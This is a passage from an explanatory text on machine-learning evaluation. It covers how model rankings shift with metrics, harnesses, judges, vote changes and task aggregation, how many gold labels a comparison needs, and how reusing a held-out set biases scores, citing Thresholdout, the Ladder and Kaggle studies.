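Tau was at least 0.70 between any two of the three metrics, but the top system depended on the metric. The system dots.ocr came first by edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn the output into the reference text. Youtu-Parsing came fourth by edit distance but first by BLEU and METEOR, which reward matching words and phrases.

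These three metrics are similar because they all compare the same pieces of output with the same pieces of reference text. Changing the reference text had a larger effect. OmniDocBench supplies it in two formats, which come from the same annotations but divide the page differently. If the scoring program matches text segment by segment, it can pair a correct passage with the wrong piece of reference text and give it almost no credit. GLM-OCR ranked second and RolmOCR 14th under one combination of format and matching method, but they ranked 13th and fifth under another. Afolabi and Lee do not establish which ranking is closer to human judgement.

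The rank of the leading model, dots.ocr, also depended on which pages were used. It ranked tenth on academic papers alone, though some of that drop may be luck, because each document type supplies only part of the pages. On the scans, it fell from first to sixth, even though tau between the two rankings was 0.80.

Many reversals are too small to distinguish from noise. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) ranks 16 vision-language models by three related measures, which it calls retentions. Between any two of these measures, 20 to 39 of the 120 pairs of models changed order, but the difference between the models was clearly distinguishable from zero under both measures in only one to four of those pairs. This criterion is strict and probably misses some real reversals. Comparing the retentions with a score for a different quality produced more reversals that met the criterion,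 including 6 to 11 between models from different families.

### Changing the harness

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 open-weight chat models on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 harness configurations. Twenty-four of these combine six orders of the answer options with four prompt formats, and take the answer from the text the model generates. The other two use likelihood scoring, which picks the option to which the model assigns the highest length-adjusted probability.

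The reference configuration labels the options with letters, keeps their original order and uses written answers. Kendall's tau between its ranking and those of the other configurations averaged 0.42, which means that switching configurations reversed the order of about 29% of the 66 model pairs on average. The table shows some pairs of models that are adjacent in the reference ranking.

| Higher model | Lower model | Reference gap | Configurations that reverse the pair |
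|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-12b | qwen3-14b | 0.1 points | 21 of 26 |
| qwen3-4b | gemma4-e4b | 4.8 points | 12 of 26 |
| gemma4-31b | llama3.3-70b | 4.8 points | 8 of 26 |
| qwen3-32b | qwen3-4b | 5.2 points | 1 of 26 |
| mixtral-8x7b | llama3.2-3b | 8.2 points | 0 of 26 |

The pair that reversed 21 times had a reference gap of only three questions, so its order was never reliable. Reversals of larger gaps are more worrying. If one model is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the 3,679 questions, the standard error of their gap is √(0.2/3,679), or about 0.7 points. The lead of qwen3-4b over gemma4-e4b is more than six times that, yet it reversed in 12 configurations. Adding questions would not have prevented this, because changing the harness changes the scores the models would get even with unlimited questions.

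Four models came first under at least one configuration. Gemma4-31b led in 16, by a median of 4.9 points, and qwen3-14b led in eight, by a median of 2.7 points. The other two each led once, one by a single question and the other by three. In one pair of prompts that differed only in how the options were labeled, gemma4-31b came first with letters and qwen3-14b came first with digits, regardless of the order of the options. Mixtral-8x7b, which ranked 11th in the reference configuration, was in contention for first place under likelihood scoring.

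Some of these configurations probably measure more than knowledge. Gemma4-31b's scores ranged from 31% to 89%, and guessing would give 25%. A score of 31% may mean that the model did not answer in the expected form, or that the scoring rule does not suit chat models. Parupudi did not separate wrong answers from unreadable ones. A company that saw such a score would probably suspect a fault in its evaluation harness. But even when the configurations with likelihood scoring are excluded, gemma4-31b ranked first in 16 and qwen3-14b in eight.

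Parupudi also argues that the order of neighbouring models depends on fragile questions, which a model gets right under some configurations and wrong under others. These questions accounted for 95.7% of the average gap between neighbours, while the models were tied on the questions that both answered stably. However, most of any gap had to come from fragile questions, because only 2% to 9% of the questions were stable for both models in a pair.

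Model rankings can depend on details of how a benchmark is run. In *When Benchmarks Are Targets* (2024), Alzahrani and colleagues changed the order of the answer options and the method of selecting an answer, and some models moved several places on a popular leaderboard.

Agents' scores can depend even more on the harness. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can work out how to act in unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on the same day with one that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models. These results cover only one model, so they do not demonstrate a change in ranking, but a competitor that scored 80% would be ahead of Astra's lower score and behind its higher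 one. The higher score may be more relevant to a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's features.

### Changing the judge

When a model grades the answers, the ranking can change because the judge is inconsistent or because another judge has different standards. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured both effects. Four models judged a fixed set of answers from ten models, and each judge repeated every judgement ten times. The judges ran at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model's output repeatable.

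Arena-Hard uses a judge to compare each model's answers to 500 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, two runs gave different verdicts on 4.9% of these comparisons, but the top one, top three and top five contained the same models every time. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, 5.2% of verdicts changed, and the top three contained different models in more than half of all pairs of runs. The difference between the judges probably comes from near-ties around third place.

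Replacing the judge usually changed the model ranking more than re-running the same judge. Tau between different judges' Arena-Hard rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.87. The lowest value was between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ordered roughly 13 of the 45 model pairs differently. Rankings were more similar across judges on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts, where tau ranged from 0.87 to 0.96.

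Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings of models, mostly based on a vendor selling one model as better than another or a public leaderboard ranking it higher. Twelve held in all ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, but only eight held in every run by every judge that tested them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge to rank itself above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. It may favour its own answers, but a length limit had also cut off some answers, and the judges may have penalised this differently.

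The limited number of prompts was a larger problem than inconsistent verdicts. In Gemini 2.5 Pro's Arena-Hard ranking, six of the nine pairs of adjacent models were too close to order with confidence. When Ayyagari removed the judge's randomness from the calculation, the number was still six.

### Changing a few votes

Chatbot Arena uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn votes between pairs of answers into a strength θ for each model, where model i beats model j with probability 1/(1 + e^(θj − θi)). In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) looked for the fewest votes that could change the ranking. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, changed the most influential votes first, then refitted the strengths. They built on *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large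 Language Model Rankings* (2026), in which Huang, Shen and colleagues changed the top ranks by deleting votes.

In a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, reversing three votes or deleting five was enough to change which model ranked first. In a set of 3,355 expert comparisons from MT-Bench, it took 46 reversals or 92 deletions.

These figures describe the most damaging votes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed up to 30 Arena votes at random, the ranking stayed almost the same. But the leader was nearly tied with the runner-up. Each model took part in about 1,800 votes on average, so roughly 3,600 votes directly affect the gap between the top two. If each vote moved the gap by a similar amount, sampling error would typically move it by √3,600, or 60 votes' worth. A lead that five votes can erase, even unusually influential ones, is probably well within that range.

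Overlapping confidence intervals give some warning that a small change in the data could reverse two models' ranks. Reversing a single vote was enough to swap the Arena models in 22nd and 23rd place, but it took 12 reversals to put the lower model far enough ahead that their confidence intervals did not overlap. Across all the datasets tested, meeting this stricter condition took 13 times as many alterations on average as simply swapping the order.

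Removing a model, as happens when a company retires one, can also reorder the others. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Arena data, which eliminated 6.2% of the votes. Twenty-eight other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. The same test on MT-Bench left the order unchanged.

### Changing the whole dataset

Rankings can also stay the same after very large changes. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built an image dataset to be as different as possible from ImageNet, keeping only its size and number of classes. They took the main network architectures that researchers had developed for ImageNet over the years and trained each from scratch on the new data. The architectures ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and the improvement of each architecture over earlier ones correlated strongly between the two datasets. Salaudeen and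 Hardt note that absolute accuracy, by contrast, typically drops sharply even after small changes to a dataset. The same contrast appeared in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, described earlier, where the 13 leading models moved by at most one place on one of the new test sets.

*ImageNot* is good evidence that a better architecture tends to stay better on new data. It is weaker evidence about finished models, because Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every network on the new dataset, which a company buying a finished model usually can't do. The architectures also span years of progress, so the gaps between them are probably larger than those between checkpoints of one run.

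A benchmark for search engines gave a more mixed result. In *MS MARCO*, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021) resampled the 5,793 public queries of a document-search leaderboard 1,000 times, and the top entry stayed first in 91% of resamples. Every entrant had also run 45 private queries that did not count towards the public score. On these, the top entry ranked third or fourth on average, depending on the metric. With more thorough relevance labels from NIST, it ranked fifth or sixth.

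Forty-five queries is a small sample, and some competitors may have trained on earlier NIST labels. The top public entry still ranked near the top of about 40 entries on the private queries and clearly beat the organisers' baseline. Choosing by the public ranking therefore yielded a strong system, but not reliably the best one for the private queries.

### Combining several tasks

Many leaderboards combine scores from several tasks, so the choice of tasks can determine which model ranks first. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues argued in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) that this favours models whose strengths happen to match the chosen tasks.

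*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a multi-task benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. An ordinal benchmark ranks the models on each task and combines the rankings, while a cardinal benchmark combines the scores.

Adding a weak model can change the winner of an ordinal benchmark. If model X beats model Y on three tasks and loses on two, X has the better average rank, 1.4 against 1.6. Suppose a third model, Z, loses to Y on every task but beats X on the two tasks that X lost to Y. With Z included, X's average rank worsens to 1.8 while Y's stays at 1.6, so Y ranks first.

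| Model | Rank on tasks 1 to 3 | Rank on tasks 4 and 5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Z | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

Y is now first, although neither X nor Y has changed. Combining the rankings differently can't remove the problem altogether. Arrow's impossibility theorem, from voting theory, applies to rules for combining rankings of three or more candidates. If such a rule always respects a unanimous preference and no single voter dictates the result, the order of two candidates must sometimes depend on how voters rank a third.

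Cardinal benchmarks avoid this problem, but their rankings depend on how each score is scaled. Suppose model X scores 80 on a coding task and 60 on a four-option test, while model Y scores 75 and 64. X leads on average, 70 to 69.5. If we then correct the four-option test for guessing, so that 25% becomes 0 and 100% stays at 100, the scores of 60 and 64 become 46.7 and 52. Y now leads on average, 63.5 to 63.3, even though the correction is reasonable and leaves the order on each task unchanged.

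Either change could reverse the order of X and Y only because X was better on some tasks and Y on others. If X had been better on every task, it would have ranked above Y on each one, and rescaling a task would not have put Y ahead on it.

In experiments on seven cardinal and 11 ordinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt found that benchmarks with more disagreement between their tasks' rankings ("diversity") also had combined rankings that were more affected by irrelevant changes ("sensitivity"). *BenchBench* (2024), a software package from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems based on their work, gives two examples of such changes: adding weak models, and changing a metric in ways that shouldn't matter.

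Stability alone is a poor reason to prefer a benchmark. If every task ranked the models identically, the combined ranking would be very stable, but any single task would give the same ranking. Diverse tasks provide more information, most of it in the separate task scores rather than the combined ranking.

### When to expect a different ranking

A larger test reduces sampling error but not the effect of the harness, metric or judge. Suppose one model is 2 points better than another on average across all reasonable harnesses, and the gap varies between harnesses with a standard deviation of 3 points. Suppose the two models also differ on a fifth of the questions. The table gives the chance that a single test ranks the worse model higher.

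| Questions | If the harness has no effect | If the harness shifts the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16% | 29% |
| 5,000 | under 0.1% | 26% |

Using ten times as many questions almost eliminates the risk of a reversal if the harness has no effect, but barely reduces it if the harness does have one. A larger gap between the models' scores helps in both cases. With an 8-point gap and 500 questions, the chance of a reversal is only about 1% even when the harness has an effect.

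The top scores tend to be close in large pools of models. If true ability is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best two models are on average 3.7 points apart in a pool of four, 2.4 in a pool of 16 and 1.8 in a pool of 100. A pool of 100 contains 4,950 pairs, so some of them will almost certainly change order under any new measurement. A few reversals in such a pool are therefore little reason to distrust a benchmark.

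Composite scores can also bring models closer together, because a model that is strong at coding and weak at mathematics may have the same average as one with the opposite strengths. A small change in the weights can then change which one ranks higher. The choice between them still matters a great deal to a customer who needs only one of those skills.

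## How many gold labels does a check need?

Gold labels are expensive, so a company should work out how many it needs before it starts grading. In the earlier example, checkpoint D won with a proxy score of 80 but had a gold score of 61, while checkpoint C had a gold score of 64. About 50 graded repairs are enough to show that D's proxy score was inflated, but showing that C was better than D takes about 2,600.

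### Comparing two candidates on the same items

The number of items depends on the gap the company wants to detect and on how noisy the comparison is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for two models tested on the same items. With one answer per item, it comes to this:

number of items = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the per-item difference / gap²

The per-item difference is one candidate's gold mark minus the other's. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons between equally good candidates, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real gap of the stated size.

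With pass-or-fail marks, the difference is zero whenever both candidates pass or both fail. Its variance is therefore close to the share of items that one passes and the other fails. If that share is 15% for C and D, detecting their 3-point gap takes about 1,300 items (7.85 × 0.15 / 0.03²).

| Gap between the candidates | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 11,800 |
| 2 points | 2,900 |
| 3 points | 1,300 |
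| 5 points | 470 |
| 10 points | 120 |

If one reference answer is enough to mark both candidates, 1,300 items need 1,300 labels. If engineers have to judge every repair, they would make 2,600 judgements. If the company tested C and D on different problems instead of pairing them, each checkpoint would need about 4,100 problems, because one might happen to get easier ones.

The formula assumes that the items are independent. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error of a model's score. Getting back to the original error would require nine times as many items. A company whose test problems come from a few code repositories could face the same difficulty. Comparing many candidates also requires stricter significance tests. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons,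 re-analyses a public ranking and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models are not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Miller also recommends sampling several answers to each question. In one of his examples with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question from each model instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. This works well when a script does the grading. When experts grade every answer, grading ten answers to one question takes as much work as grading one answer to each of ten questions, but using ten questions gives a more precise result.

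More items can't remove a grader's preference for one candidate. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 judgements by nine model judges, one of them deliberately weak. With a single judge scoring answers from 0 to 5, the smallest detectable difference between two systems was 0.41 to 1.24 points at the usual benchmark sizes. Even with unlimited items it would be 0.40 to 1.09 points, which is more than the median improvement of 0.28 in a sample of published papers. The judges almost stopped disagreeing when they compared two answers directly, but they then favoured whichever answer came first. Human graders can have such preferences too, so the company should divide the items among several engineers.

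### Measuring the winner's inflation

Inflation is often much larger than the gap between close rivals, and measuring it requires grading only the winner. D's gold marks have a variance of 0.61 × 0.39, or 0.24. To detect that D's true score is 19 points below the announced 80, the company needs 7.85 × 0.24 / 0.19², or about 50 graded repairs to new problems. Estimating D's gold score to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 370 graded repairs.

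The saving depends on the inflation being large. If D's score were inflated by only 3 points, detecting the inflation would take well over 1,000 repairs.

### Prediction-powered inference

The company can get a more precise estimate from the same number of gold labels by also running the cheap script on many more items. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for combining the gold labels with the script's scores, which can be used to estimate an average score.

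1. Score the candidate by the proxy on a large set of items that played no part in the choice, and take the average.
2. Get gold labels for a random subset of those items.
3. On that subset, subtract each proxy mark from the gold mark and average the differences.
4. Add this average difference to the proxy average from the first step.

Suppose the script gives a checkpoint an average of 0.80 on 5,000 items. On 200 of them, chosen at random, the script's average is 0.79 and the engineers' is 0.62. The corrected estimate is 0.80 + (0.62 − 0.79) = 0.63. The correction is right on average however bad the script is, because the script's errors on the random subset are typical of its errors on the whole set.

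We can also write the same sum as 0.62 + (0.80 − 0.79). In this form, the estimate starts from the gold average, and the script adds only one point. The script's marks suggest that the 200 labelled items were slightly harder than the rest, and the extra point corrects for that.

The proxy improves precision just as modestly here. The 200 gold labels alone give a standard error of 3.4 points. If the script's only errors are passing bad repairs, it disagrees with the engineers on 17% of repairs, and the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.7 points, about the same as 320 gold labels alone would give. If the script also fails some good repairs, raising the disagreement to 23%, the standard error is 3.2 points. Once they disagree on more than about 27%, the corrected estimate is less precise than the gold labels alone.

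*PPI++* (2023) deals with this problem by giving the proxy less weight when it is inaccurate. In the second form of the sum, it multiplies the script's contribution (0.80 − 0.79) by the factor that makes the result most precise. With this factor and a very large set of proxy scores, the share of gold labels saved is the square of the correlation between proxy and gold marks. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the labels, 0.7 saves about half, and 0.9 saves 81%.

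This is the correlation across items for one candidate, so it can be low even when the proxy ranks whole models well. In the example, the correlation can be at most 0.66 because the averages are 0.79 and 0.62. The script therefore can't save more than about 43% of the labels, however many items it grades.

The company should estimate a separate correction for each candidate it compares. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the assumptions used to correct a model judge may hold better for one candidate than another. If the script overrates D by 17 points and C by 12, applying D's correction to both would leave a 5-point error in their comparison.

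### Why a model judge may save at most half the labels

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how much expert labelling a model judge can replace. If the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, then no unbiased method that combines the judge's verdicts with a random sample of gold labels can save more than half of the gold labels.

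For example, if a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge gives the wrong verdict on 10 answers, the judge is most useful when it catches all 10 of the model's failures and wrongly rejects 10 correct answers. Half of the 20 answers it rejects are then correct. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44, so it saves 44% of the labels. A judge that accepted all 100 answers would also be wrong on 10, but it would save no labels.

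Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible reduction in gold labels on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chat models. With yes-or-no verdicts, the reduction was less than half except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often far smaller. The judges date from 2024, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, so it still applies to a better judge if the models have improved as much.

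The limit is looser where checking an answer is easier than producing one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, it could save up to three quarters of the labels. Grading a proof against a worked solution and a marking scheme may be one such case.

A check still needs gold labels even when the judge has a high agreement rate. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge agreeing with experts 85% of the time could still overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. In the worst case, it could rank two models in the wrong order even though their true scores were almost 30 points apart.

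### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose the company can afford 600 gold labels for its four checkpoints. If it divides them equally, each checkpoint gets 150, and the standard error of the difference between C and D is about 3.2 points. If it labels only C and D, each gets 300, and the standard error falls to 2.2 points. The winner and the checkpoints closest to it should therefore get most of the labels.

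However, a lower-ranked checkpoint's proxy score may be far too low. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that choosing by proxy scores alone can fail when the proxy's bias differs between candidates. In one of its simulations, this method never found the best option. The company can guard against this by first grading all four checkpoints on the same 30 items, which uses 120 judgements and leaves 480 for the leading checkpoints. This first round would reliably detect only leads of about 20 points or more.

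A check also needs fewer labels if it skips the questions that both candidates answer identically, since they get the same mark on those whatever the gold label is. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) labels only a random sample of the items on which the two models differ. If C and D gave the same answer on 80% of 1,300 multiple-choice questions, the company would need labels for only the other 260. If they differed on fewer than 1% of the questions, the company would know without any labels that their accuracies were within 1 point of each other.

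Balachandran tested this on updates to small models, with known labels. When the old and new models differed on more than 1% of items, showing that an update had not lowered accuracy by more than 1 point took a median of 327 labels, against 2,906 when every item was labelled. In a separate comparison on 29 updates, an adaptation of prediction-powered inference needed more labels than labelling every item (a median of 2,845 against 2,098), because it still used many labels on items where the models agreed. The method Balachandran tested requires that identical answers get identical marks, so it would save almost nothing on bug repairs, which nearly always differ in their text.

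For repairs, the company can instead focus on cases where two proxies disagree. Suppose the script passes 1,000 of a checkpoint's repairs, and a model reviewer accepts 800 of them and rejects 200. Engineers grade a random 100 from each group.

| Reviewer's verdict | Repairs | Graded | Bad repairs found | Repairs that each graded one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 800 | 100 | 4 | 8 |
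| Rejected | 200 | 100 | 50 | 2 |

The engineers found 54 bad repairs among the 200 they graded, or 27%. That figure is far too high because they graded disputed repairs at four times the rate of the others. Each graded repair represents 2 repairs if it was disputed and 8 if it wasn't, so the weighted estimate is (4 × 8 + 50 × 2) / 1,000, or 13.2%. A simple random sample would need about 330 labels to be equally precise.

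The gain depends on how well the disagreement predicts the script's errors. If the engineers had rejected the same share of both groups, this allocation would have been less precise than a simple random sample. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) likewise finds that the benefit of such methods depends on the cheap rater's overall error, how unevenly its errors are spread, and the variance of the expensive ratings. In tests on 23 real datasets in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025), a method that chooses which items to label found the best model with 15% to 82% fewer labels than the strongest alternative, depending on the dataset.

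### Looking at the results more than once

Gold labels usually arrive in batches, and stopping as soon as the difference looks significant causes false alarms. If the company tests two equally good checkpoints at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, it will find a significant difference at some point about 14% of the time. With ten batches, this rises to 19%. If it plans five tests in advance, it can keep the overall false alarm rate at 5% by using a level of about 1.6% for each test.

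A sequential test lets the company check the result after every label. Suppose the company has promised that a released model solves at least 60% of customers' problems. In one version of the test, which works like a series of bets, the company starts with an imaginary stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 0.8 whenever engineers accept a repair and by 1.3 whenever they reject one. If the true rate is exactly 60%, the stake stays the same on average, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.3 = 1. If the rate is higher, the stake shrinks on average. So if the promise is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the company keeps checking.

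The company can raise the alarm when the stake reaches 20. If the true rate has fallen to 45%, reaching that stake typically takes about 70 labels. If the rate has fallen only to 55%, the company needs smaller bets and about 600 labels.

Running such a test against every possible score, and keeping the scores it has not ruled out, gives a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals that all contain the true value with, say, 95% probability, so the company can stop whenever the interval is narrow enough. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) combine this with model judges, and send an item to a human more often when the human's label is hard to predict. On Chatbot Arena data, they needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide, while the best competing method needed 1,100. A fixed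 random sample, analysed only once, would need at most about 385 labels for a 95% interval of that width. Because being able to stop at any time requires more labels, a company that needs only one answer on a known date is better off fixing its sample size.

The company also has to set its alarm threshold before seeing any labels, or it can move the threshold to suit the result. With 200 items, it would often miss a 5-point drop, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that an update is safe. Balachandran's method therefore uses a tolerance, such as 1 point. The company approves an update only when the whole interval for the loss in accuracy is below the tolerance, and raises an alarm when the whole interval is above zero. With a 1-point tolerance, twelve approved updates in a row could still lose almost 12 points in total, so the company should sometimes compare the newest model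 with a much older one.

If a model judge does the monitoring, the threshold has to allow for its errors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the judge's error rates from a small gold-labelled set. Suppose the company will tolerate a failure rate of 10%, and the judge flags 80% of bad repairs and 5% of good ones. At a true failure rate of 10%, it would flag 0.05 + (0.80 − 0.05) × 0.10, or 12.5% of repairs, so the threshold should be 12.5%. If the judge actually flags 8% of good repairs, the threshold should be 15.2%. An error of a few percentage points in the estimated rates can therefore cause a false alarm or hide a real failure.

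### Drawing the gold items

All these calculations assume that the company draws its gold items without regard to which candidate won on them. Suppose C and D are equally good, but on the original 500 problems D alone solved 55 and C alone solved 45, so D won by 2 points. If engineers re-grade the repairs to those 500 problems and agree with the script, D will still be 2 points ahead. The extra labels would only make the company more confident in a lead that was luck, because the expected lead on new problems is zero.

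Picking problems because D did well on them would make the bias worse. So would sending a repair to the engineers only after a customer complains, because the outcome would then decide which repairs they see. Oversampling disputed repairs is safe because the company assigns every repair a known, nonzero chance of selection before seeing its gold label.

The company should therefore fix its shortlist first, as Zhang and colleagues do, and then draw new items at random.

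## How often can a held-out set be used before it stops being held out?

A held-out set gives an unbiased score only if the developer's choices did not depend on its items. Suppose the developer grades a checkpoint on new problems and finds that it handles database faults badly. The developer then trains on more database faults and grades the next checkpoint on the same problems. No problem has leaked into the training data, but the first checkpoint's results on these items shaped the second. If the set happens to include unusually many database faults, the second checkpoint's score will be too high. After enough rounds like this, the gold evaluation becomes another proxy.

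The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the analysis is finished. Few developers can collect a new gold set for every decision, so they need to know how much each use of an existing set reduces its reliability.

### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how bad reuse can get. Its example is modelled on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants submit predictions, and a public leaderboard shows how they score on some of the hidden answers. Kaggle uses the remaining answers for the final ranking. If every answer is yes or no, an entrant who knows nothing about the task can do the following.

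1. Submit many lists of random guesses and note their public scores.
2. Keep the lists that scored above 50%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the kept lists.
4. Submit the result.

Blum and Hardt used 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which determined the public score. On average, a kept list is right on about 50.6% of those 4,000. The excess over 50% is luck, but a majority vote adds up the small advantages of hundreds of lists. The table gives the expected scores.

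| Random lists submitted | Best single list, public score | Majority vote, public score | Majority vote, other 8,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81.4% | 50% |

Picking the best list produces the ordinary winner's curse, which grows very slowly as more lists are scored. The majority vote inflates the score far more, even though only the final submission depends on earlier scores.

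### Why adaptive choices cost more

If a developer fixes k candidates before seeing any results, the chance that at least one score on n items is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). With 95% confidence, all the errors are therefore below

√(ln(40k) / 2n)

The error is 3.6 points for 4,000 items and 1,000 candidates. It rises to only 4.7 points for a million candidates, because it grows with the square root of log k, where k is the number of candidates.

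When each candidate can depend on earlier scores, the bound has to cover every candidate the developer might have tried. A score on n items can take n + 1 values, so there are n + 1 possible second candidates, (n + 1)² possible third ones, and (n + 1)^(k−1) possible candidates at step k. The logarithm of that number is roughly k × log n, so the bound on the error grows with √k instead of √(log k). The majority vote's bias does grow at this rate, in proportion to √(k/n), until the score gets close to 100%. Submitting 100 times as many lists makes the bias about ten times as large.

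This counting argument also suggests a remedy. If the test reveals less each time, fewer different candidates can follow from its answers.

### Thresholdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm called Thresholdout that reveals the held-out score only when it differs noticeably from the training score. The developer chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B.

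1. Add random noise to T to get a working threshold.
2. For each query, such as a model's accuracy, calculate the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
3. If the two differ by less than the working threshold plus fresh noise, return the training average.
4. Otherwise, return the held-out average with a little noise added, reduce B by one, and draw a new working threshold.
5. Stop answering when B reaches zero.

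Suppose T is 4 points and a model scores 80% in training. If its held-out score is 78%, Thresholdout will usually answer 80%, and the developer learns only that the two scores are close. If its held-out score is 70%, the answer will be about 70% and will use one unit of the budget. The noise prevents any single held-out item from having much effect on the answers, a property called differential privacy.

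Dwork and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, all the answers to m queries are within τ of the true values with probability 1 − β. This holds until B queries have had training averages that are wrong by more than τ/2. The number of held-out items has to be at least a constant times

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × the smaller of B and √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ))

The number of queries appears only inside a logarithm, so a developer can make very many as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

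However, the constants are very large. For 1,000 queries, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the conditions in the proof require about 70 million held-out items. Drawing a new sample for every query would take only about 2 million in total. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they used less noise in their experiments.

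One experiment used 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases with random labels, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. From 10,000 attributes, the analyst chose 500 that seemed to correlate with the labels in both sets and combined them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the ordinary held-out set was over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%. When 20 of the attributes carried a real signal, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

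The guarantee doesn't require the first estimate to come from training data. The company could use its selection score instead and query the gold set only through Thresholdout. But if the script scores every checkpoint 10 points too high, the gap between the two scores will exceed the threshold on every query and soon use up the budget. The company would first have to subtract that constant error from the script's scores.

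### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm is simpler. It tracks only the best score so far and ignores small improvements.

1. Choose a step size η, such as 1 point.
2. Score each new submission on the hidden answers.
3. If it beats the displayed best by more than η, display the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise, display the old best again.

If the displayed best is 70%, a submission that scores 70.6% leaves it at 70%. One that scores 71.4% raises it to 71%, and a later submission then has to score above 72% to raise it again. The displayed score can rise at most about 1/η times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the hidden answers.

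With a suitable step size, the displayed best stays close to the true best after k submissions, with an error of order

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

No method can guarantee an error below order √(log k / n) when scoring k candidates on n held-out examples, even if the candidates are fixed in advance. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, came closer to this limit with a randomised version of the Ladder algorithm, whose error shrinks as n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3).

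This guarantee is also loose at realistic sizes. For 4,000 answers and 1,000 submissions, Blum and Hardt's theorem limits the error only to about 22 points. The method did better in their experiments, which used a version that chooses its own step size and accepts an improvement only if it exceeds one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. Against an attack that combined random guesses by majority vote, its error was no larger than the error expected by chance in the best-scoring random list. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, it produced nearly the same ranking as the usual leaderboard, so honest entrants would have lost little.

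The Ladder has two practical weaknesses. It does not tell a developer whether a failed candidate was slightly or much worse, and anyone with several accounts gets several sets of answers. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### What happened in real competitions

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) looked for this damage in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It compared every submission's public score with its score on the private answers, which entrants could not see until the end. Kaggle usually splits the answers at random, so the two parts should be equally hard.

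"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" found very little overfitting in Kaggle competitions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within 2 points, and it was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger differences, but one had a faulty split and the others had very small test sets or data from only seven people. The busiest competition had 35,247 submissions, and even among its top 10% the two scores matched closely. In the second busiest, the top submissions' public scores were about a point higher than their private scores.

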